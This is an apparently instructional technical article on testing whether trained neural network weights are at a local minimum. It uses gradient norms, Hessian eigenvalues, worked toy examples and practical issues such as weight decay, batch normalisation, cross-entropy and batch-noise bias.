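# Checking whether a trained neural network has reached a local minimum: gradient norm, smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the power method

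## What a local minimum is, and what the gradient and the Hessian can show

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data, usually as an average over all the examples. Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. When the loss stops falling, the weights may be at a local minimum, where no small change can lower the loss. They may also be near a saddle point, where the loss surface is level but falls away in some direction, or at a point where the surface is not level and progress has stopped for another reason, such as noise in the steps.

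People want to know which of these has happened because the loss curve alone can mislead. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* that plateaus of high error surround the saddle points of high-dimensional problems, slow training and create the illusion of a local minimum. The answer also matters for analysis methods that assume a trained network is at a minimum.

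The usual check for a local minimum measures the length of the gradient and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Both measurements can be wrong in practice, and even exact values are not always enough to determine whether a point is a local minimum.

### Slope, curvature and the kinds of level point

The loss L(θ) is a function of θ, the list of the network's n weights. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its Euclidean length, the gradient norm ‖∇L(θ)‖, is the slope in that direction. A stationary point, or critical point, is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is exactly zero.

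The Hessian, H, is the symmetric n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes as weight j changes. The loss along the straight line through θ in the direction of a unit vector v is a curve, and its second derivative at θ is vᵀHv, the curvature along v. The curve bends upward at θ if the curvature is positive and downward if it is negative.

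Because H is symmetric, it has n real eigenvalues with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector v satisfies Hv = λv, and the curvature along v is its eigenvalue λ. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the lowest curvature in any direction, and the largest, λ_max, is the highest. The loss therefore curves downward in some direction exactly when λ_min is negative. Checking this is feasible for a network with millions of weights because λ_min can be found without computing all n eigenvalues.

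A local minimum is a point with some small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. It is strict if every other point in the ball has a higher loss. A saddle point is a stationary point with points of both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close to it. A saddle point is strict if λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian, is negative. A stationary point is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue.

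Usage of these last terms varies. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) counts local maxima as saddle points and uses "non-degenerate" to mean "strict". In the sense used here, a saddle can be both strict and degenerate, with one negative eigenvalue and one that is zero. The negative eigenvalue shows that such a point is not a local minimum. When λ_min is exactly zero, the Hessian alone cannot show whether a critical point is a local minimum.

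### Which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient

Suppose the loss has continuous second derivatives. Three facts then connect local minima with the gradient and the Hessian.

- First-order necessary condition: at a local minimum the gradient is zero.
- Second-order necessary condition: at a local minimum λ_min is zero or positive.
- Second-order sufficient condition: if the gradient is zero and λ_min is positive, the point is a strict local minimum.

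The gradient must be zero at a local minimum, because wherever it is not zero, a short step against it lowers the loss. Cartis's *Lecture 2*, from an Oxford course on continuous optimisation, uses the Taylor expansion to give short proofs of the two conditions on curvature. Because the gradient is zero at a stationary point, the linear term drops out, and a step s from that point changes the loss by exactly ½sᵀH′s, where H′ is the Hessian at some point along the step. If the curvature in some direction is negative at the stationary point, by continuity it stays negative for a short distance, so a short step in that direction lowers the loss. If the curvature is positive in every direction at the stationary point, it is also positive in every direction throughout some small ball around it, so every step inside the ball raises the loss.

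A point can meet the necessary conditions for a local minimum without meeting the sufficient ones, as Cartis shows with x³ and x⁴. Both functions have first and second derivatives of zero at x = 0, but x⁴ has a strict minimum there and x³ has no minimum.

*Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) arranges the notions in a chain: a strict local minimum is a local minimum, a local minimum is a second-order point (gradient zero, λ_min not negative), and a second-order point is a critical point. In general, none of these implications holds in reverse. The check is therefore much better at ruling out a minimum than at establishing one. A nonzero gradient is enough to rule one out. So is a negative eigenvalue, whatever the size of the gradient, because at least one of the two opposite steps along the eigenvector does not raise the loss to first order, and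 the negative curvature then lowers it. The sufficient condition for a minimum requires a gradient of exactly zero and positive curvature in all n directions.

### Two weights: a saddle and a valley

The smallest network with two layers multiplies its input by one weight, w, and the result by a second, a. Train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1, and half the squared error is

L(w, a) = ½(wa − 1)².

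The gradient has the components (wa − 1)a and (wa − 1)w. The Hessian has the rows (a², 2wa − 1) and (2wa − 1, w²).

At (0, 0) both components of the gradient are zero, and the rows of the Hessian are (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are +1, in the direction (1, −1), and −1, in the direction (1, 1), so the origin is a strict saddle. The loss along the two diagonals confirms this. With w = a = t it is ½(t² − 1)², which falls from ½ as soon as t moves away from zero, and with w = t and a = −t it is ½(t² + 1)², which rises.

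Gradient descent becomes very slow near this point. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient norm is only 0.014, but the loss is still 0.4999, and its lowest possible value is zero. In *Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots*, Frye (2019) states that a gradient at or near zero does not prove that a point is optimal, and that a stationary point with an indefinite Hessian (eigenvalues of both signs) can occur at any loss value.

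At (1, 1) the gradient is again zero. Both rows of the Hessian are now (1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2, along (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1). The sufficient condition fails because λ_min is zero. The point is still a minimum, because the loss is a square and cannot be negative, and here it equals zero. This argument requires knowing the lowest value the loss can take, which the gradient and the Hessian at the point don't show.

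The zero eigenvalue arises because multiplying w by any nonzero factor and dividing a by the same factor leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The minima form a curve, wa = 1, so no point on it is a strict minimum. Pascanu and colleagues describe this kind of shape as a gutter and illustrate it with the bottom of a wine bottle, where the lowest points form a ring and the Hessian is singular (has a zero eigenvalue) at each of them. In the toy loss, the straight line in the direction (1, −1) leaves the curve of minima, and the loss along it is ½t⁴, whose second derivative is zero at t = 0. Near-zero eigenvalues are also normal in less trivial networks. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) found that they make up most of the spectrum at the end of training.

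The only stationary points of this loss are the origin and the curve wa = 1, so its only saddle, the origin, is strict. Jin, Ge and colleagues point out that when all saddles are strict, the second-order points are exactly the local minima. If we know beforehand that a loss has this property, a λ_min of zero at a stationary point is enough to prove that the point is a minimum. Mathematicians have proved the property for some problems. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) lists tensor decomposition, phase retrieval and matrix completion among them, with suitable regularisation terms and under mild conditions. In these problems, every second-order point is also a global minimum. If we add a third layer to the toy network, a λ_min of zero at a stationary point no longer proves a minimum.

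### Three weights: a point where the test has no answer

With three weights in a row, the loss is ½(abc − 1)². The gradient's first component is (abc − 1)bc, and the other two follow the same pattern. All three are zero at the origin. Every entry of the Hessian is also zero there, because each of its terms contains at least one weight as a factor. All three eigenvalues are therefore zero, so the second-order necessary condition holds.

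Along the line a = b = c = t, the loss is ½(t³ − 1)² = ½ − t³ + ½t⁶. It falls for small positive t and rises for negative t, so the origin is a degenerate saddle. The third derivative taken once with respect to each weight is −1 there, which reveals the descent. The gradient and the Hessian are both zero, as they are at the bottom of a quartic bowl such as a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴, so they can't distinguish this saddle from a minimum.

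Any point (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0 is also stationary, and its Hessian has the eigenvalues |a|, 0 and −|a|. These points are strict saddles, so the test detects them, but the negative eigenvalue shrinks toward zero with a. At (0.001, 0, 0) the smallest eigenvalue is −0.001, and a measurement error of that size could make this strict saddle indistinguishable from the degenerate saddle at the origin, or from a minimum.

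Frye acknowledges that where the Hessian vanishes in some directions, one needs derivatives of third or higher order to tell whether the point is a local minimum. He sets the problem aside because such information is hard or impossible to obtain, and presumes that the second-order criterion is good enough. For n weights, the array of third derivatives has n³ entries. His presumption is a reasonable working assumption about the loss, but no measurement of λ_min can confirm it.

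### Equal eigenvalues, different answers

A single zero eigenvalue of the Hessian can leave it unclear whether a point with zero gradient is a minimum, even when the other eigenvalues are positive. In an example from Ahmadi and Zhang, the function x₂² − x₁²x₂ has a zero gradient at the origin, and its Hessian there has the eigenvalues 2 and 0. The function ½(wa − 1)² has the same gradient and eigenvalues at (1, 1), which is a minimum. But the origin is not a minimum of x₂² − x₁²x₂, because along the parabola x₂ = ½x₁² the function equals −¼x₁⁴, which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

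If two points have exactly the same gradient and Hessian eigenvalues, computing the eigenvalues more accurately cannot tell them apart. Plotting the loss along straight lines through the point also fails on this example, because near the origin the function decreases only along curved paths. It is constant along the line x₂ = 0, and along every other line through the origin the x₂² term dominates for short steps, so the function rises.

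For cubic polynomials, Ahmadi and Zhang found three conditions that together hold at local minima and nowhere else. Besides the two necessary conditions, they require the gradient of the polynomial's purely cubic part to vanish on every direction that the Hessian sends to zero. A computer can check all three in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For polynomials of degree four or higher, deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is strongly NP-hard, a result that goes back to work by Murty and Kabadi. This means that no algorithm can decide all such cases in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

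The two-weight toy loss already has degree four, yet a few lines of algebra were enough to settle it above. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a family of problems with ever more variables, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a particular network. It does imply that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can give the right answer for every smooth loss at a point where λ_min is zero.

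### The approximate version

A training run never delivers a gradient of exactly zero. Optimisation theory therefore works with tolerances, and for that it needs a limit on how fast the Hessian can change from place to place. Let ρ be a number such that, between any two points, the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance between them. (The size of the change is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference of the two Hessians.) In the definition that Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues use, θ is an ε-second-order stationary point if

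‖∇L(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√(ρε).

The square root is there partly to make the units match. The gradient and its tolerance ε are in units of loss per weight, the Hessian is in loss per weight squared, and ρ is in loss per weight cubed. √(ρε) is therefore in loss per weight squared, as are the Hessian's eigenvalues. With this choice, a single tolerance, ε, governs both conditions.

Choosing √(ρε) as the curvature tolerance also makes the two conditions about equally strict. The convention comes from *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*, in which Nesterov and Polyak (2006) prove that the second-order Taylor expansion misstates the loss after a step of length r by at most ρr³/6. If λ_min = −γ, a step of length r along its eigenvector, in a direction that is not initially uphill, therefore lowers the loss by at least γr²/2 − ρr³/6. This bound is largest at r = 2γ/ρ,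 where it equals 2γ³/(3ρ²). For γ = √(ρε), that is two thirds of √(ε³/ρ). Following a slope of ε downhill over a distance of √(ε/ρ) lowers the loss by √(ε³/ρ) to first order, which differs only by the constant factor. The definition therefore allows slopes and negative curvature whose guaranteed decreases in loss are below roughly this size.

Nesterov and Polyak combined both conditions into one number. With their free parameter set to ρ, this number is the larger of √(‖∇L‖/ρ) and −2λ_min/(3ρ). Both quantities are distances in weight space, and the number is zero only where the exact necessary conditions hold.

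Other papers use two independent tolerances. *NEON2*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, calls a point an (ε, δ)-approximate local minimum if the gradient norm is at most ε and λ_min is at least −δ. In the paper, checking the second condition means either confirming that λ_min is at least −δ or producing a unit vector along which the curvature is −δ/2 or lower. Anybody can check the vector with one further computation, but the confirmation rests on a search that found no such vector, and in the paper's theorems it holds only with high probability.

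A saddle can satisfy the definition of an "approximate local minimum". The origin of ½(abc − 1)² is a saddle that does so for every positive ε and δ. Whether a point passes also depends on the tolerance. At the nearby point (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the gradient norm is 0.017 and λ_min is −0.1995, and close to the origin ρ is about 1.15. The point passes with ε = 0.05, which gives a curvature threshold of −0.24, but fails with ε = 0.02, which raises the threshold to −0.15. The loss there is 0.499 and could go down to zero, so a report that a network "passed" means little without ε and the value of ρ or δ used with it.

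Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because each way of failing comes with a way to lower the loss. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues show that if the absolute curvature is at most ℓ in every direction, one step of gradient descent with step size 1/ℓ lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2ℓ). Where the gradient is within tolerance but λ_min is at or below −√(ρε), they add a small random push and then continue with ordinary gradient descent. After about ℓ/√(ρε) steps, the loss has, with high probability, fallen by an amount of order √(ε³/ρ), where both figures omit logarithmic factors. They conclude that gradient descent with these pushes reaches an ε-second-order stationary point almost as quickly as plain gradient descent reaches a point with a small gradient. Their main theorem guarantees that the run visits such a point at least once, but not that it ends at one, which is a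 reason to measure the gradient and λ_min at the final weights.

The bound from Nesterov and Polyak also gives a positive result, the closest the check comes to proving that there is a minimum. If λ_min equals a positive number μ and the gradient norm is below μ²/(3ρ), the loss at every point at distance μ/ρ from θ is higher than at θ. The lowest point in the ball of radius μ/ρ around θ must therefore lie inside the ball, not on its edge. The Hessian changes by less than μ between θ and that point, so all curvatures there are positive and the point is a strict local minimum, although θ is probably not exactly on it. For a gradient tolerance of ε, a λ_min above √(3ρε), about 1.7 times √(ρε), is enough.

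### What each reading permits one to say

Based on these results, "clearly negative" means below −√(ρε) and "clearly positive" means above √(3ρε). For a real network, ρ is rarely known, so whoever runs the check has to estimate it or choose the thresholds by judgement. The table applies when both measurements are accurate.

| Gradient norm | λ_min | What one may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
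| Above ε | Any value | The weights are not at a stationary point, and so not at a local minimum. A small enough gradient step lowers the loss. | Whether a minimum or a saddle is close by |
| At most ε | Clearly negative | The weights are not at a local minimum. The loss falls along the eigenvector, in at least one of its two senses. | Whether an exact saddle point is close by, and how far the loss can fall |
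| At most ε | Near zero, on either side | The weights satisfy the approximate second-order condition. | Whether they are at or near a minimum, a gutter of minima, a degenerate saddle or a weak strict saddle |
| At most ε | Clearly positive | A strict local minimum lies within a distance of λ_min/ρ. | Whether much lower minima exist elsewhere |

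## Deciding which loss, which data and which weights are tested

A training run involves several functions that people call "the loss", and the same weights can be at a local minimum of one but have a nonzero gradient on another. These functions differ in which examples they average over, whether they include a penalty on the weights, and how they treat the random parts of training.

The test can give very different results for different losses, as the two-weight network from the previous section shows. At w = a = √0.9, or about 0.949, the network outputs wa = 0.9 for the input 1. The table gives the gradient norm and λ_min at these weights for five losses.

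| Loss | Gradient norm | λ_min | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example with target 1 | 0.134 | 0.1 | Not stationary |
| One example with target 0.8 | 0.134 | −0.1 | Not stationary, with negative curvature |
| Average over both examples | 0 | 0 | Stationary, Hessian undecided |
| Target 1, with weight decay of 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | Strict local minimum |
| Target 1, averaged over dropout with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Stationary, Hessian undecided |

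### Training set, fresh data or a sample

The first three rows differ only in their data. The loss averaged over both examples has a minimum here, because 0.9 is the best compromise between the two targets, but the loss on either example alone doesn't even have a stationary point here. Finding out why training stopped therefore requires the loss over the whole training set. A minimum of that loss will generally have a nonzero gradient on fresh data, which is relevant to generalisation but not to whether the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) had finished. If a run uses each example only once, training aims to minimise the expected loss over the source of the data, and any finite set is a sample from that source.

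Samples also distort the curvature. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) compared Hessians of a residual network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, and found that the eigenvalues were spread much more widely on a batch of 128 than on the full data. Small batches therefore tend to make λ_min too negative (see the section on large language models).

### Weight decay, and what the optimiser does with it

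Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, this is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where c is the decay coefficient and θ is the weight vector. The penalty adds cθ to the gradient, so at a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the plain loss is −cθ, not zero. If c = 0.0005 and ‖θ‖ = 100, this gradient has norm 0.05, and further training will not reduce it.

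With other optimisers, the penalised loss can also be the wrong function to test. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, which leaves the decay out of this division, so the decay is no longer equivalent to a penalty on the loss. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), Xie and Li prove, under mild conditions on the optimiser's settings, that if AdamW converges when run on the full training set, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of the plain loss with no weight allowed to exceed 1/c in absolute value, where c is the decay coefficient.

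An example with one weight shows why. Under a steady gradient, Adam's step has the size of the learning rate η however large the gradient is, while decay pulls the weight back by ηc|w|. The two cancel at |w| = 1/c. For the loss ½(w − 20)² and c = 0.1, AdamW converges to w = 10, where the plain gradient is −10. The plain loss has its minimum at 20 and the penalised loss at about 18.2, so testing for a zero gradient fails on both losses even though the optimiser has converged. The right first-order test here is whether the gradient is zero for every weight inside the box and the downhill direction points outward for every weight on its boundary. Since the theorem assumes convergence and no sampling noise, it is better evidence about which function to test than about where a real run ends up.

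Normalisation layers cause a more basic difficulty when the loss includes a penalty on the weights. Such a layer divides its input by the input's size, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive number does not change the output. The gradient of the plain loss is therefore perpendicular to those weights, while the gradient of the penalty points along them, so the two cannot cancel. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) conclude in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that the penalised loss has no stationary point unless these weights are zero. In practice, layers add a tiny constant to the divisor. This creates stationary points, but only where the layer's input is about as small as that constant and the curvature is very large.

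Training can still settle into a steady state. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) describes the balance for SGD, in which each step at right angles to the weights lengthens them a little and weight decay shortens them again. We know without measuring that the penalised loss of a scale-invariant network will fail the test, so only the plain loss is worth checking.

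### Dropout and data augmentation

Dropout sets each hidden value to zero with probability q during training and divides the surviving values by 1 − q. If we apply it to the hidden value of the toy network and average over the randomness, the loss becomes

½(wa − 1)² + ½ · q/(1 − q) · (wa)².

This is smallest at wa = 1 − q, which explains the last row of the table. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) use the term "explicit regulariser" of dropout for the difference between the expected training loss and the plain loss. Data augmentation, which randomly flips, crops or otherwise alters the training images, has a similar effect. Fort, Brock and colleagues point out in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) that it changes the expected loss and gradient of each example as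 well as adding noise.

Random augmentation can keep gradients noisy late into training. In the experiments of *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022), the spread of gradients between random batches persisted with augmentation but vanished quickly without it, as the network overfitted. A gradient from one random draw can therefore be large even at an exact minimum of the averaged loss. One can either switch the randomness off, which tests the loss without dropout or augmentation, or draw one fixed set of dropout patterns and altered images and average over it throughout the check.

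Every Hessian-vector product must use the same random draw, because the methods for finding λ_min rely on multiplying by the same matrix each time. In *Position*, Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) describe how their software library curvlinops checks for this by computing the loss, the gradient and a Hessian-vector product twice and comparing the results.

### Batch normalisation: training or evaluation mode

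Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each hidden value and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode, both come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The objective is then the expected loss of a random batch, which Itin notes is different from the loss of the training set treated as one batch. In evaluation mode, the layer uses running averages stored during training. These are constants, so rescaling the preceding weights changes the output, unlike in training mode.

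Switching between training and evaluation mode can change the curvature by orders of magnitude. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, measured the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) for wide residual networks on CIFAR-100. For a network trained without an L2 penalty on its weights, the norm was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in training mode and 9.8 × 10⁻¹² in evaluation mode, a factor of more than 20,000. With the penalty, it only halved, from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The effect does not seem to go in the same direction for every network. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) reports eigenvalues of large magnitude in evaluation mode for another residual network. A curvature threshold chosen for one mode may therefore not work in the other.

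Training mode is suited to finding out why a run stopped, and evaluation mode to studying the network that people will use. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) argues for training mode when plotting the loss, because once the weights change, the stored averages no longer suit the network and the loss can explode. But it acknowledges that applications use evaluation mode, and leaves the choice between the two open.

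### Last weights or averaged weights

The weights can keep moving after the loss curve goes flat. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely. In an extreme case from *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024), the loss of a regression stayed the same to the last printed digit for 1,000 steps while the size of the weights kept jumping between two bands.

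Some practitioners therefore keep an average of the weights over many steps. This average is a different point, so it needs its own check. If a weight with the loss ½w² alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the gradient norm is 0.1 at every step but zero at the average. Averaging can also raise the gradient norm. In the toy network with target 1, (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both minima, but the gradient norm is 0.99 at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). Batch normalisation in evaluation mode also needs its stored means and variances recomputed for the averaged weights.

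### Cross-entropy may have no minimum to find

Sometimes the chosen function has no minimum anywhere. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With one weight, one example and two classes, it can take the form

L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)).

The slope is −1/(1 + e^w) and the curvature is e^w/(1 + e^w)². Both approach zero as w grows but never reach it. At w = 5 they are −0.0067 and 0.0066, and at w = 10 they are −0.000045 and 0.000045. The run will eventually pass any fixed gradient tolerance, with a positive λ_min, although the loss has no stationary point. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature gives Newton's estimate of the distance to the minimum. Here the estimate is 1 + e^(−w), so it stays just over one unit however large w becomes.

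The stricter guarantee in the previous section, which requires a gradient below μ²/(3ρ), avoids this mistake if ρ is correct. For large w, the slope, the curvature μ and the rate at which the curvature changes are all about e^(−w), so the gradient stays at about three times that limit.

The same thing happens in deep networks when some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Suppose that multiplying all the weights θ by s multiplies the output by s^k, as in ReLU networks without biases or skip connections. Let m be an example's margin, which is its output with the sign chosen so that positive means correct. Then θ·∇L is −k times the average of m/(1 + e^m). This is negative when every margin is positive, so no setting that classifies every example correctly is stationary.

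*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the length of the weight vector instead grows without limit during training. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the vector's direction still converges. Their theorem covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from a point where the network already classifies every example correctly and the loss is low enough. If the outputs are also smooth enough, the angle between θ and −∇L tends to zero, so this angle is more informative than the gradient norm for such a run.

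In the one-weight example, w grows like the logarithm of training time. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) also shows roughly logarithmic growth of the weight norm after the loss comes close to zero, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100.

Conflicting data can restore a finite minimum. If nine of ten identical examples have one label and the tenth has the other, the minimum is at w = ln 9, about 2.2. Adding a penalty also restores one, and with c = 0.001 the one-example loss has a minimum near w = 5.2.

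### Kinks from ReLU

The conditions in the previous section assume continuous second derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0. Away from the kinks, the test still works, but only within the smooth piece around the point. On a kink, the gradient and the Hessian depend on the direction of approach. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that if M training examples put a hidden unit exactly at its kink, up to 2^M smooth pieces can meet at the point.

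Such points are rare among all possible weights, but they can be more common among minima. The function |x| has its minimum at a kink, and its gradient norm is 1 at every other point, however close. The function −|x| has the same gradient norms but no minimum. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) use these two functions to argue for a different definition of stationarity, under which a point is stationary only if no direction from it slopes downhill. Their paper and the one by Yun and colleagues both provide exact tests for local minima in some cases, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and Yun and colleagues present theirs as a theoretical algorithm.

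A second problem arises even when the weights are not on a kink, because automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing derivatives, leaves out the sudden change of slope at each kink. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) demonstrates the omission, and Itin treats the missing part as a separate "singular" curvature. An example is the average of |w − t| over many examples, with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each term is a sum of two ReLUs, and its computed second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the average is very nearly ½(w² + 1), whose curvature is 1. Negating the average changes its curvature to −1, and the computed value is still zero. For a ReLU network, λ_min therefore describes the smooth piece around the weights, and that piece may be much smaller than one training step.

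### Coordinates change the size of eigenvalues but not their signs

Suppose we describe the weights by new coordinates φ, with θ = Sφ for some invertible matrix S. The Hessian becomes SᵀHS, and for any vector v,

vᵀ(SᵀHS)v = (Sv)ᵀH(Sv).

So the curvature along v in the new coordinates has the same sign as the curvature along Sv in the old ones. The number of negative eigenvalues is the largest dimension of a subspace in which every direction has negative curvature. An invertible S preserves dimensions, so this number stays the same. The same argument works for positive eigenvalues, and so the number of zero eigenvalues cannot change either. The invariance of these three counts is called Sylvester's law of inertia.

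Adam divides each weight's step by its own divisor, which amounts to a change of coordinates of this kind. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors, held fixed during the check. In Itin's account, Adam then acts like ordinary gradient descent with momentum on a loss whose Hessian is P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). A weight with a divisor of 0.0001 and a curvature of −0.001 has a curvature of −10 in these coordinates. The gradient also changes, to P^(−1/2)∇L, so a tolerance is meaningful only if its coordinates are stated. When the change of coordinates is nonlinear, the law holds only at stationary points. For example, the loss L = x has no curvature in x, but substituting x = e^u gives L = e^u, which curves upward in u.

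Adding a weight-decay penalty to the loss changes the Hessian from H to H + cI, where I is the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by c. With c = 0.0005, a λ_min of −0.0003 becomes +0.0002, so the test no longer finds a direction of negative curvature.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes the result of such a check should give:

- the examples used, whether they are the full training set, fresh data or a fixed sample, and whether the loss is a sum or a mean over them (for 50,000 examples, a sum makes the gradient and every eigenvalue 50,000 times larger);
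- the optimiser, the decay coefficient, the weights it applies to, and whether the tested loss includes the penalty, with or without the factor ½;
- whether dropout and augmentation were on, and if so, how many fixed draws the loss averages over;
- the mode of batch normalisation and, in training mode, the batches;
- the training step, and whether the weights are the last ones or an average;
- the loss function, the training accuracy and the weight norm over time, which together reveal a run toward infinity;
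- the activation function, because of the kinks;
- the coordinates, plain or preconditioned, in which the gradient norm, λ_min and their tolerances apply.

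## Measuring the gradient norm and deciding whether it is small enough

With the loss, the data and the weights settled, the first measurement is the gradient norm. It takes one pass over the chosen dataset and costs about as much as one epoch of training:

1. Load the weights and keep them fixed until the end.
2. For each batch, compute the gradient of the loss summed over its examples, and add it to a running total.
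3. Divide the total by the number of examples. If the tested loss includes a penalty on the weights, add the gradient of the penalty once.
4. Square the entries, add them up and take the square root.

The norm has to be computed after combining the gradients of all the training examples, because these gradients partly cancel. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the gradients for targets 1 and 0.8 both have norm 0.134 but sum to zero. The gradient norms in a training log can't replace this calculation, because each comes from a single batch and the weights change between batches.

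### Why a single batch gives too large a norm

Let g be the gradient over the full dataset, and σ² the average squared distance between g and the gradient of a single example. A batch of B randomly drawn examples has the gradient g + ξ. The error ξ averages to zero over many draws, and its average squared length is σ²/B. The cross term 2g·ξ also averages to zero, which leaves

E‖g + ξ‖² = ‖g‖² + σ²/B.

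For ‖g‖ = 0.4, σ = 10 and B = 256, the expected squared norm of the batch gradient, ‖g‖² + σ²/B, is 0.16 + 0.39 = 0.55, so a typical batch has a gradient norm of about 0.74. At an exact stationary point with the same noise, the norm would be about 0.63, so a batch of this size barely distinguishes the two cases. To keep noise from inflating the norm by more than 5%, B must be at least about 10σ²/‖g‖², which is 6,250 here. If the true norm were 0.01, the same rule would require 10 million examples.

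In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Their estimate of the gradient norm fell from 2.68 on the smallest sample to 0.70 on one about 500 times larger. Each time the sample size doubled, the gap between the squared norm and its final value roughly halved, as the formula predicts. They settled on samples of 160,000 images.

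When a full pass is too expensive, the inner product of the gradients from two independent batches gives an unbiased estimate of ‖g‖². If the errors are ξ₁ and ξ₂, then

(g + ξ₁)·(g + ξ₂) = ‖g‖² + g·(ξ₁ + ξ₂) + ξ₁·ξ₂,

and every term after the first averages to zero. The estimate still has a spread. With the numbers above, and noise spread evenly over 100 directions that include the direction of g, one pair of batches gives 0.16 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Single estimates can be negative when ‖g‖ is small, and one should average them as they are, because discarding the negative ones would bring the bias back. With K batches, the average over all pairs is

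(‖g₁ + … + g_K‖² − ‖g₁‖² − … − ‖g_K‖²) / (K(K − 1)),

which needs only a running sum of the gradients and a running sum of their squared norms. The same method suits runs that use each example once, since any dataset is then only a sample.

### Why there is no universal threshold

Whether an accurately measured gradient norm of 0.4 is small depends on the units of the loss and of the weights. It also depends on the number of weights, because 100 million components of 0.0001 each give a norm of 1. Even with the architecture and loss function fixed, the norm can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In the two-weight network with target 1, the gradient norm is |wa − 1| times √(w² + a²). The network computes the same function at w = a = √0.9 as at w = 10, a = 0.09, with a loss of 0.005 at both points, but the norm is 0.134 at the first and 1.0 at the second.

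It is more useful to estimate how much the loss could still fall. The first section gave a guaranteed decrease for one gradient step, which is ‖g‖²/(2λ_max) if the curvature does not exceed λ_max along the way. If ‖g‖ = 0.4 and λ_max = 100, the guaranteed decrease is 0.0008, which is negligible for a loss of 2.4. If the guaranteed decrease is large enough to matter, the run has not finished. A small value is much weaker evidence that it has finished, because the formula uses the largest curvature for every direction.

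The Newton estimate takes each direction's own curvature into account. It is the distance from the current loss down to the lowest point of the second-order approximation:

½gᵀH⁻¹g = ½ Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ,

where gᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. Take two directions with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and a gradient component of 0.01 along each. The guaranteed decrease is 0.000001, while the Newton estimate is 0.005, about 5,000 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the flat direction. The Newton estimate also has the advantage that it is in the units of the loss and does not change when one rescales the weights by an invertible matrix.

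This estimate fails for the Hessians that neural networks usually have. If an eigenvalue is zero and the gradient has a component along its eigenvector, the estimate is infinite. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, a small error in gᵢ or λᵢ can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Negative eigenvalues contribute negative terms, which can cancel the positive ones. With eigenvalues 1 and −1 and a gradient of (0.1, 0.1), the estimate is exactly zero, although the second-order approximation has no minimum.

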